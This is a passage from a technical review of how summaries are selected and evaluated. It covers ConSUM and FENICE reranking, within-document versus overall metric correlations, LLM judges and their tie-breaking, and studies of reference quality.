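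They chose the weight by averaging several metrics, including those ConSUM uses to select summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, FENICE alone had the same average as the combination with *w* = 0.75. On XSum, that combination scored much higher than FENICE alone, but *w* = 0.25 scored slightly higher still.

### What happened to ROUGE

Soetedjo and colleagues tested ConSUM with BART, PEGASUS and T5, each trained on the dataset it was tested on, and with Llama-3-8B, which had no such training. The table gives results on CNN/DailyMail when the first three models produced their candidates by epsilon sampling. The last column is MENLI's entailment score, which is high when everything in the candidate follows from the gold summary. The oracle row shows the best possible choice for each column separately.

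| Selector | ROUGE-1 | FIZZ | Entailed by gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.96 | 39.36 | 4.46 |
| FENICE | 40.52 | 55.83 | 5.96 |
| MBR with MENLI | 40.36 | 47.26 | 11.29 |
| ConSUM with FENICE | 40.60 | 52.44 | 10.44 |
| Oracle | 51.85 | 84.22 | 23.82 |

Without reranking, the output is a single random sample, so recoveries can be calculated from these figures. Selecting by FENICE gained 0.56 of a possible 11.89 ROUGE-1 points, a recovery of 5%. Its recovery was 37% on FIZZ, which, like FENICE, checks whether the source supports the output. If the scores are jointly normal, FENICE's within-input correlation is therefore about 0.37 with FIZZ and 0.05 with ROUGE-1.

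Adding agreement to FENICE hardly changed ROUGE. It lowered the FIZZ score somewhat but brought the summaries closer in meaning to the gold ones. Part of that gain may arise because MENLI was used both to select summaries and to grade them, although the two uses run in opposite directions.

The recovery was similar for Llama-3's samples, where FENICE raised ROUGE-1 from 34.83 to 35.15, which is 5% of the gain from an oracle that reached 40.88. On XSum, FENICE recovered 3% of the oracle's gain with epsilon sampling and 1% with Llama-3. The gold summaries in XSum are single sentences, while Llama-3's summaries averaged 116 tokens, so none of Llama-3's could match them well.

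SummScore's recovery on CNN/DailyMail was much higher than FENICE's, though with a different generator. SummScore favors summaries that resemble the source, which helps where gold summaries reuse the source's wording, whereas FENICE does not score a summary higher for using the same words.

With beam search on XSum, by contrast, ROUGE fell sharply in the most varied pools. The table compares the decoder's top choice with FENICE's choice in three kinds of pool, averaged over BART, PEGASUS and T5.

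| Pool | Candidates | ROUGE-1 | FIZZ | Entailed by gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 4 (PEGASUS 8) | 42.17 → 41.84 | 25.78 → 27.99 | 17.95 → 19.16 |
| Diverse, two groups | 8 (PEGASUS 16) | 42.09 → 40.70 | 25.95 → 30.45 | 17.94 → 19.93 |
| Diverse, 16 groups | 16 | 41.78 → 37.96 | 25.05 → 33.23 | 16.62 → 19.84 |

In the last row, FENICE's choices share fewer words with the gold summaries, but the gold summaries are more likely to entail them. The choices' probability of contradicting the gold summaries also fell, from 27% to 22%. More cautious choices could produce this pattern, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims is more likely to be entailed and less likely to contradict the gold summary.

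The comparison is with the decoder's top choice, not a random candidate. Diverse beam search gets its variety partly from texts to which the model assigns lower probability, so any selector that often departs from the top choice will tend to get lower ROUGE scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show that supported candidates in these pools resemble the gold summaries less than other candidates do.

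MBR, which doesn't use the source, lowered ROUGE-L from 34.64 to 29.67 in the 16-group pool, slightly more than FENICE did (to 30.04). Most of FENICE's drop therefore probably comes from giving up the top choice, not from checking the source. FENICE's recovery is positive even here if a random candidate averages less than 37.96 on ROUGE-1.

### The human test of ConSUM

Soetedjo and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. BART had generated the candidates with 16-group diverse beam search. For each article, three workers rated five summaries from 1 to 5 on factuality, informativeness and fluency, and then ranked them. The table gives the average ratings.

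| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSUM with FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.63 |
| MBR with MENLI | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 | 4.57 |
| BART's top choice | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 | 4.56 |
| ConSUM with FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 | 4.48 |
| Gold | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 | 3.92 |

ConSUM with FENICE came first, but only 0.07 above BART's top choice, and ConSUM with FIZZ scored below BART's top choice. With 50 articles and ratings this close to the maximum, the order of the four systems could be due to chance. The gold summaries scored below all four by a much larger margin, so a selector whose choices resembled them more closely would not necessarily have received higher ratings from these workers.

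The workers did not rate candidates chosen by FENICE or FIZZ alone. The test therefore cannot show whether adding agreement to the source check improved the choices, or whether readers prefer candidates chosen by a reference-free metric to those chosen by a reference-based one.

Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among the workers, with an average rank correlation of 0.703. But for each article they kept only the highest of the three correlations between pairs of workers. If all three workers had put the gold summary last and ranked the other four at random, without ties, this method would still have given an average of about 0.67, so the reported figure could mostly reflect agreement that the gold summaries were worst.

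In one published example, MBR, FIZZ and FENICE each chose a summary with a factual error. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, a four-month-old baby spent 22 hours under rubble. His father called the army, which searched until midnight and returned the next morning. MBR and FIZZ each chose a summary in which the father searched for 22 hours before calling the army. FENICE chose one that correctly gave 22 hours as the time the baby was trapped, but wrongly described the army as searching all night.

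### Why support and ROUGE diverge

An article supports many different summaries, and a consistency metric doesn't measure whether a summary includes the facts the reference writer selected. Dozens of summaries with hardly a fact in common could all get top FENICE scores, while their ROUGE scores would depend on how closely they matched the reference summary.

The two kinds of metric agree somewhat on errors, because a wrong name or number usually fails to match the gold summary too. But such an error may reduce overlap by only a word or two, much less than choosing different facts does. This fits the small positive recoveries in the sampled pools.

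Metrics can disagree when the gold summary contains claims that the document does not support. In the XSum story about the plane that landed on a beach, only the gold summary mentions Portugal. A candidate summary that guesses "Portugal" gains a matching word under ROUGE but should score lower under FENICE and FIZZ, because the document does not support the guess, even though it is true. Pernes and colleagues consider ROUGE unreliable whenever the gold summary contains such claims.

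The same conflict can arise when metrics guide training instead of selection. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes training summarisers to prefer outputs that factuality metrics rate highly. For one BART model, this training raised AlignScore, which measures consistency with the source, from 61.9 to 86.6 but lowered ROUGE-L from 36.4 to 33.9.

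## Correlation studies: agreement with people overall and within one document

Most of these selection experiments used one automatic metric to score the outputs chosen with another. Researchers who develop a metric usually test it by having people rate several systems' summaries of the same documents and calculating how strongly the metric's scores correlate with the ratings. They can calculate this correlation at three levels, only one of which measures how well the metric would choose among candidates for a single document.

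### Three levels of correlation

Write *m*ᵢⱼ for the metric's score of the summary that system *j* wrote of document *i*, *h*ᵢⱼ for its human rating, and *K* for a correlation coefficient. A system-level correlation first averages each system's scores and ratings over all the documents. An overall correlation treats every summary as a separate data point. A within-document correlation compares the summaries of one document at a time and averages the results over *n* documents:

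$$K_{\text{system}} = K_j(\bar{m}_j, \bar{h}_j), \qquad K_{\text{overall}} = K_{ij}(m_{ij}, h_{ij}), \qquad K_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_j(m_{ij}, h_{ij})$$

The coefficient is often Pearson's *r*, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or Kendall's τ, which uses only their order. τ is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs.

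Suppose that a metric scores three summaries of an easy document and three of a hard one:

| System | Easy document, rating | Easy document, metric | Hard document, rating | Hard document, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |

Across all six summaries, the metric's correlation with the ratings is 0.54, because it gives higher scores to summaries of the easy document, where every system did better. Within each document the correlation is −1, so a selector using this metric would return the worst summary for both documents.

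System-level correlations can also mislead. If a metric makes random mistakes on individual summaries, averaging over 100 documents cancels most of them, so the metric can rank systems well and still be unreliable for choosing among summaries of one document.

### Tests on news summaries

The two best-known tests of summarisation metrics both use 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of summaries from 16 models. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues tested the metrics against the experts' ratings alone. The experts had also agreed poorly with one another until a second round, in which they could see each other's scores and reconsider their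 own.

The table gives system-level τ for some of the metrics. ROUGE used 11 references per article, far more than usual. SummaQA, BLANC and SUPERT are reference-free. SummaQA measures how well a summary answers questions about the source, and BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words masked in the source. The last two rows are simple counts. Density is the average length of the copied passage that each summary word belongs to.

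| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SummaQA | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| BLANC | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| SUPERT | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

With so few systems, a τ below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance. None of these metrics reliably tracked coherence, and only ROUGE-1 tracked relevance. The reference-free metrics did slightly better than ROUGE-1 on consistency. However, all except three sets of summaries averaged at least 4.65 out of 5 for consistency, so the raters saw little difference between most systems.

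REALSumm is the dataset from *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020). It covers 25 systems, 11 extractive (they copy sentences from the source) and 14 abstractive (they can write new ones). Bhandari and colleagues split each gold reference into short facts, about ten on average, and had four crowdworkers mark which facts each summary contained instead of rating the summary. One reference about a Bayern Munich match against Porto had 13 facts, and BART's summary contained seven of them. The summary also named the stadium, but this did not count because the reference did not mention it.

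These scores measure how much of the reference's content a summary covers, which favours reference-based metrics, the only kind Bhandari and colleagues tested. ROUGE-2 was the best metric for comparing abstractive systems. On datasets from 2008 and 2009, other metrics had done better, including MoverScore, which compares texts by the distance between their word vectors.

REALSumm also shows that a metric can agree with people much better within documents than across systems. For extractive systems, MoverScore's correlation with the human scores was only 0.05 across systems but 0.74 within documents. This is likely because the extractive systems were about equally good on average, which left little difference between systems to measure. They could still pick quite different sentences for any one article. A developer who rejected MoverScore because of the 0.05 would have missed a good metric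 for choosing among outputs, at least for tasks with gold references.

### Metrics that track length, fluency and copying

Density had the highest correlation with consistency in the SummEval table, although it measures only copying. Systems that copy long passages rarely contradict the source, so a reference-free metric can rank systems much as the experts do just by detecting copied text. Detecting copied text is little help in choosing among candidates that all copy about the same amount.

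Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found evidence that reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue may depend on spurious correlations with word overlap, length and perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text high probability. According to *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), they observed that these metrics often correlate better with such features than with human scores.

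The reference-free metrics made many errors when ranking the strongest abstractive systems of the time. Durmus and colleagues reduced these errors by designing a metric to avoid relying on misleading features, so the problem does not seem inherent in scoring without a reference.

How much a shortcut harms selection depends on the candidate pool. A preference for long summaries has no effect when candidates are equally long, but SummScore chose the longest WikiHow candidate from PEGASUS 64% of the time. LLM judges may have such preferences too. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025) looked for measurable text features that track ratings by people and by GPT models. Telling the models to use the features that tracked people's ratings brought the models' ratings closer to people's.

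### When metrics disagree with one another

A metric that separates good summaries from bad ones may not separate good ones from each other. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) found that metrics that behave alike on the older datasets, where most summaries are mediocre, strongly disagree on high-scoring summaries. Without human ratings of such summaries, there was no way to tell which metric to trust.

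In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues revisited the experiments and found that the metrics disagree in any narrow range of scores, high or low. They suggest that summaries within a narrow range are similar and therefore hard to rank.

Statistics predicts this effect. Suppose that quality and score correlate at *r* over a wide range of summaries, with the same scatter around the line throughout. If a researcher keeps only summaries of similar quality, so that quality varies *u* times as much as before, the correlation becomes

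$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.44 when the spread of quality halves and to 0.24 when the spread shrinks to a quarter. SummEval and REALSumm compare summaries from different systems, some much better than others. Candidates that one model writes for one document usually differ less, so a metric's within-document correlation in either dataset probably overstates how well the metric would choose among them.

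Reference-free and reference-based metrics can also rank systems differently. *Assessing Inter-metric Correlation for Multi-document Summarization Evaluation* (Ridenour, Agrawal and Olabisi, 2022) calculated system-level correlations among eight metrics of each kind. It used two datasets with one source document per summary (CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum) and three with several, covering news stories, peer reviews of scientific papers, and tweets. There was almost no consistent agreement between the two kinds of metric, and some correlations on SAMSum were negative.

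The reference-based metrics mostly agreed with one another on all the datasets. The reference-free metrics agreed with one another on single documents but not on sets of documents. Ridenour and colleagues suggest that the documents in a set are too varied to compare consistently with a summary. For example, reviewers of the same paper can flatly disagree.

They conclude that the two families measure different qualities and recommend reporting some metrics from each. But two unreliable measures of the same quality would also fail to correlate. The charts leave out correlations that are not statistically significant. With ten systems, about as many as they ran themselves, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, so the charts could omit moderate agreement between the families.

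### How an overall correlation of 0.47 becomes a recovery of 21%

Landesberg's experiment used four responses to each chat prompt. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels, but the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27, and its recovery was only 21.0%.

To explain the difference, Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Some prompts get good responses from every model, and others get poor responses from all of them. The remaining variance is between responses to the same prompt.

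The overall correlation combines the two parts:

$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

The *r* within prompts is 0.27, so the second term is 0.06. The first term must be the remaining 0.41, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.53 between the prompt averages. A judge equally good at recognising easy prompts would still have an overall correlation of 0.41 if it ranked the responses to each prompt at random, and only 0.63 if it ranked them perfectly.

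Two further results show that the overall correlation is a poor guide to selection. Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges to match the labels better without changing the order of the scores. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery practically unchanged. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although its ability to tell the other four responses apart had not changed.

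The four responses came from two Llama models, one of them with two different system prompts, so the pools were more varied than repeated samples from one model would be. Landesberg also ran a pilot with four samples from a single model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the standard. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%, a very rough estimate because the pilot used just 24 prompts.

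The formula also applies to summaries, but the variance shares may be quite different. Chat prompts range from trivial questions to problems that no model can solve, whereas articles from one news dataset are more alike. If documents differ less than prompts do, the overall and within-document correlations will be closer together. Landesberg found a smaller gap between the two correlations on 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, where differences among answers to the same problem accounted for 70% of the variance in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-problem correlation 0.30 and the recovery 30%. A judge of summaries can also check each claim against the source, so GPT-5's accuracy on chat responses is a poor guide to its accuracy on summaries.

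### Ties and how to break them

GPT-5's scores tied in about two-thirds of pairs, while the labels tied in only 16.1%. When GPT-5 compared responses directly, it could often distinguish those it had scored equally. The 7,000 direct comparisons raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of those pairs, the separate scores had tied although the labels favoured one response. Direct comparison nearly always produced a choice in these cases, and 78.5% of the choices matched the labels.

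The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs were controls that set an ordinary response against a deliberately unhelpful one, and GPT-5 got nearly all of these right. If it got them all right with either method, and its separate scores did no worse than chance on the other 6,500 pairs, the controls account for at most 21.1% of the possible gain, the total that separate scoring recovered. Without the controls, direct comparison would still recover at least (61.2 − 21.1) / (100 − 21.1), or 51%, so they cannot explain most of the improvement.

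The improvement did not hold for every larger pool. With four responses, comparing every pair took six judge calls, instead of the four needed to score each response separately, and used more than twice as many tokens. It also lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is nearly four times its recovery in the main experiment, so tests this small are weak evidence of how well a method will do elsewhere.

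Scoring each response several times and averaging also breaks ties. At least two responses tied for GPT-5's highest score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts. Averaging five scores per response cut these ties to 29% of prompts but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, gave 87% of that improvement with 23% of the extra calls.

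A finer scale is another option. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate each response in a pair separately, first from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 10, and used GPT-4's preferences as the standard. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the preferred response a higher, equal or lower score than the other response.

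| Judge | Scale | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 1–5 | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 1–10 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

If a selector breaks ties at random, the finer scale raises Llama's accuracy from 71% to 75%. InternLM stays at 51%, and Prometheus at about 50%, which is no better than chance. For these two judges, the finer scale only replaced ties with what were effectively guesses. Wu and colleagues used a Prometheus judge of the same size in their MBR experiments, which may partly explain why it gained so little without references.

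A judge's internal probabilities can provide still finer scores. When a model is about to write its rating, it assigns a probability *p*(*i*) to each number *i* on the scale. Girrbach and colleagues take the weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, p(i)$$

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another summary a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but weighting each rating by its probability gives scores of 7.4 and 7.1. These weighted scores also stay the same from run to run, whereas even the most stable judges gave their most common sampled rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

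Girrbach and colleagues also tried asking the judge whether the response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. On benchmarks of paired responses, both methods usually matched or beat the 10-point scale, by up to five percentage points on average. Prometheus did not follow either prompt. For judges like this, the researchers trained a small linear probe to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. All three methods need access to the judge's probabilities or activations, which many commercial services do not provide. Scoring repeatedly or comparing pairs needs only the judge's answers.

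### LLM judges on summaries

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ROUGE, other automatic metrics and LLM judges on seven datasets with human ratings. The judges were three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the table shows their majority vote. SummaC-CV is an entailment metric. All values are Kendall's τ.

| Dataset and quality rated | ROUGE-L | SummaC-CV | LLM judges |
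|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| SummEval, coverage | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Reddit posts, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Reddit posts, coverage | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| XSum articles, accuracy | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Scientific papers, accuracy | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Government reports, coverage | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The judges did best on news, but they had no advantage over SummaC-CV on scientific papers, and their scores did not track coverage of long government reports. The correlations also depend on the set-up, as ROUGE-L's was 0.55 for accuracy on SummEval, while Fabbri and colleagues reported 0.15 for consistency.

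None of these results shows how well a judge chooses among summaries of one document. The XSum set has 239 articles with one summary each, so a judge could reach 0.62 just by identifying which articles BART had summarised badly. The SummEval figures, like those for papers and reports, appear to be based on system averages. The Reddit figures are lower, probably because they are based on individual summaries, and the judges did only slightly better than ROUGE-L there.

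In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries. They combined the ratings into one quality estimate per summary, adjusting for how strict each rater was, and did the same for the eight human raters. The two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. Dropping the models with fewer than 7 billion parameters raised it to 0.41, and also dropping the crowdworkers from the human raters raised it to 0.69, so part of the apparent disagreement between models and people came from including the crowdworkers' ratings. All three correlations pool summaries of different articles.

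The LLM judges' ratings were hardest to predict for consistency. Cong and colleagues counted a rating task as hard when the ratings stayed far from what their statistical model predicted. For consistency, 75% of summaries were hard for the LLM judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The judges' difficulty with consistency matters for selection because two candidates can be equally well written but differ in a single fact.

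*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests that situation with research reports instead of summaries. Each report is paired with a copy containing one planted fault, such as an unsupported claim, and the judge passes only if it scores the original higher. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of 14 judges, passed 47.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.0%. Ties count as failures, so these results are not directly comparable with a 50% rate for guessing. But a selector faced with a tie would have to pick at random between the sound report and the faulty one.

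The most direct comparison of ROUGE and LLM judges for selection would use their within-document correlations with human ratings on the same summaries. REALSumm includes ROUGE but no LLM judges, Landesberg's experiments include judges but neither ROUGE nor summaries, and Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison does not calculate correlations within each document. SummEval has ratings of 16 systems' summaries for each of its 100 articles, which is enough to calculate both correlations. However, its systems differ greatly in quality, so choosing among their summaries is easier than choosing among samples from one model.

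## Studies of the references themselves

ROUGE can identify a garbled candidate even with a poor reference, because the two will share few words. But a candidate that improves on the reference by including another important fact can score lower because of the extra words. A reference is therefore suitable for choosing between good candidates only if it is better than they are and the candidates closest to it are the best ones. Most studies of references test the first condition by asking readers to compare human summaries with model summaries.

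### Where the news references came from

CNN/DailyMail's gold references are highlights, the short bullet points that the two news sites published with their articles. Researchers collected them in 2015 for reading-comprehension tests, and others later joined each article's highlights into a single summary. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics have found extraneous facts and references to other articles in these texts. Similarly, XSum's BBC introductions contain some facts that are missing from the source document. Readers see the highlights and introductions next to the article, so neither has to replace it.

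Casola and colleagues tested the highlights on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for which SummEval also has ten crowdsourced summaries. They scored the highlights and the output of older systems and four language models against those ten summaries. On metrics that match words, the highlights scored below every system, with one exception. On BLEURT, which depends less on exact wording, they scored above nearly all the older systems but below all four language models. A terse style alone would reduce the highlights' overlap with other people's summaries, so low overlap does not prove that they are bad. The better BLEURT result suggests that style explains part of the gap.

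### What readers preferred

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had people compare GPT-3's news summaries with those of other systems, including BRIO, which was trained on gold references. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although BRIO's had higher ROUGE scores.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) examined whether the references were at fault by paying freelance writers for new summaries of news articles. Readers rated the best model summaries above the original references but about level with the freelancers' work. On XSum, ROUGE-L scores against the original references correlated only weakly with how faithful raters found each system. Scores against the freelancers' summaries correlated much more strongly.

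These models are now old, but later tests on news had similar results. In the ConSUM experiment, for example, crowdworkers rated CNN/DailyMail's gold summaries below the output of all four systems.

Casola and colleagues found a smaller difference with GUMSum, a dataset covering 12 genres whose human-written summaries follow guidelines meant to make them substitutes for the source. Three master's students rated five human summaries and four model summaries of each of 48 documents. The human summaries averaged 4.22 out of 5 for relevance, between GPT-4o's 4.07 and Claude 3.5's 4.26, and tied with Claude's on consistency. The students still picked Claude's summary as the best of the nine more often (17% of the time) than any given human one (9%).

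Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that human-written summaries were clearly ahead of those from much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Their five datasets cover Chinese web novels, research papers retold as news, sets of news articles about one event, recorded research talks, and EU legislation in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 documents, three crowdworkers rated six summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked them. The crowdworkers did not know that a person had written one of the six.

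The human summary won 66% to 90% of its comparisons with the models. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence.

### Why the results differ

The references are a likelier cause of the difference than better models, which can't explain it because the 2026 study used the newest models. Several of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used have summaries that people wrote for readers who might not see the source, such as official summaries of EU laws and abstracts of research papers.

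But good original references cannot be the whole explanation, because new ones did even better. Liu and colleagues had 81 crowdworkers write 120 new summaries, 24 per dataset, from the same instructions as the models. The writers had up to two hours for each summary and could consult reference works but not AI tools. On every dataset, the new summaries increased the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness by 0.03 to 0.09 points. They also make it unlikely that the models did badly only by comparison with references they had seen in training.

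The length of the source probably matters too. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length. On informativeness, human summaries scored 0.18 points higher than the models' summaries for the shortest papers and 0.54 points higher for the longest. On coherence, the models' summaries scored slightly higher for the shortest papers, and the human summaries scored higher for the longest. A typical news article is far shorter than a research paper, and GUMSum summaries are only one sentence long, so a careful writer has less room to do better than a model on these tasks.

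Liu and colleagues put more weight on the rating questions, arguing that a single question about overall preference mixes fluency with content, which favours models. However, their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and put the human ones first. The raters had scored informativeness and faithfulness separately for the same summaries, which may have made them pay more attention to content when ranking. They had also passed a test comparing their scores with those of experts, which 620 of the 787 applicants failed. Separate questions are not enough to put human summaries ahead, since the students who rated GUMSum also answered separate questions and found people and models about equal.

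A better human summary may still not be a good reference for ROUGE. Liu and colleagues found that people used a more varied vocabulary than the models and followed the order of the source less closely. If all the candidates come from one model and share its tendencies, few of their words will match such a reference, and the matches may have little to do with which candidate is best.

### Whether scoring without a reference penalises human summaries

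Deutsch and colleagues found that reference-free metrics generally gave human references poor scores. In the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues also had the five models rate and rank the same kinds of summaries using the source document, excluding each model's judgment of its own work. Unlike the metrics Deutsch and colleagues tested, the models did not give the human summaries poor scores. They preferred the human summary in 70% to 95% of comparisons, even more often than the crowdworkers did.

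Within each document, the judges' rankings of the six summaries correlated with the raters' rankings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.61 to 0.78 depending on the judge and the quality being rated. As with SummEval, samples from one model would be harder to rank.

The models favoured their own summaries. Including GPT-5.4's judgment of its own work moved the average coherence gap between human and GPT-5.4 summaries from +0.02 to −0.13. Since one judge in five caused this 0.15 shift, GPT-5.4 must have scored its own summaries about 0.75 points higher, relative to the human ones, than the other four judges did. For Claude on faithfulness, the same calculation gives 1.15 points. This bias matters less when all the candidates come from one model.

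Metrics that check a summary only against its source can still undervalue human writing. Liu and colleagues applied four factuality metrics this way to five datasets. Human summaries scored higher than the models' on four of them, but on the fifth, research papers retold as news, human summaries scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. The human score recovered when the metrics could also check claims against the web. Journalists often explain a finding with true background that is absent from the paper, and a source-only metric counts that background as an error.

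### How the choice of reference changes the ranking

Even good references can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose a second person summarises the bridge story as "The bridge is shut for six weeks after inspectors found cracks." Against this reference, candidate C, the accurate summary, has a ROUGE-1 of 0.64, A has 0.52, and B, which gives the wrong duration, has 0.40. Against the original gold reference, B was first with 0.89 and C last with 0.26.

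Using both references is not enough to correct the choice. If ROUGE takes the higher of a candidate's two scores, B still wins with 0.89, and adding references cannot lower that score. If ROUGE averages the scores, B leads C by 0.64 to 0.45, and C would move ahead only with three references that score the candidates as the second one does.

Casola and colleagues measured how much such differences affect comparisons of whole systems. They drew one human reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by average score, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows how well the rankings agreed with one another, measured by Kendall's τ. The SummEval comparison covers 20 systems, including four language models, and the GUMSum comparison covers only the language models.

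| Metric | SummEval, average | SummEval, lowest | GUMSum, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | −0.27 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | −0.07 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

On SummEval, switching from one set of references to another left about 75% of system pairs in the same order under ROUGE-1 and 93% under BLEURT. GUMSum's averages are less informative because its four systems form only six pairs. On DUC2004, a third dataset, ROUGE-1 rankings were almost identical whichever references Casola and colleagues drew. They suspect this is because the dataset's summaries are limited to 75 characters.

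Averaging over 100 articles makes the SummEval rankings more stable, but a selector must choose among summaries of a single article. Casola and colleagues also scored each human summary against the others of the same article. The human summaries varied more than the systems' summaries did, with the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores about 35 points apart on average, compared with a range of under 20 points across the systems' summaries.

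More references made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, when each candidate's score was its highest against any reference, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be as stable as BERTScore with one. ROUGE needed fewer when the scores were averaged over the references.

BLEURT's rankings were much steadier than ROUGE's, but with one reference its correlation with human ratings of individual SummEval summaries was typically lower. Adding references improved the correlations on SummEval, where the rated summaries came from older systems, but not on GUMSum's language-model summaries, for which all the metrics had weak correlations or none.

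Most summarisation datasets have a single reference per document, so these problems affect much published research. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarisation papers from three sets of conference proceedings in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore. Papers that used LLM judges did so without references in 66% of cases.

### References from stronger models

If poor references are the problem, a strong model can write better ones for little money. These can be much better than the references MBR uses, which are the other samples in the pool, because the strong model is more capable than the one that generated the pool.

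Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this with BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had two answers from different models, and a user had preferred one of them. BLEU multiplies an average of precisions by a penalty for short answers:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\bigl(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\bigr)\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the answer's *n*-word sequences that also occur in a reference, *c* is the answer's length and *r* is the reference's length. With several references, *r* is the length of the closest one.

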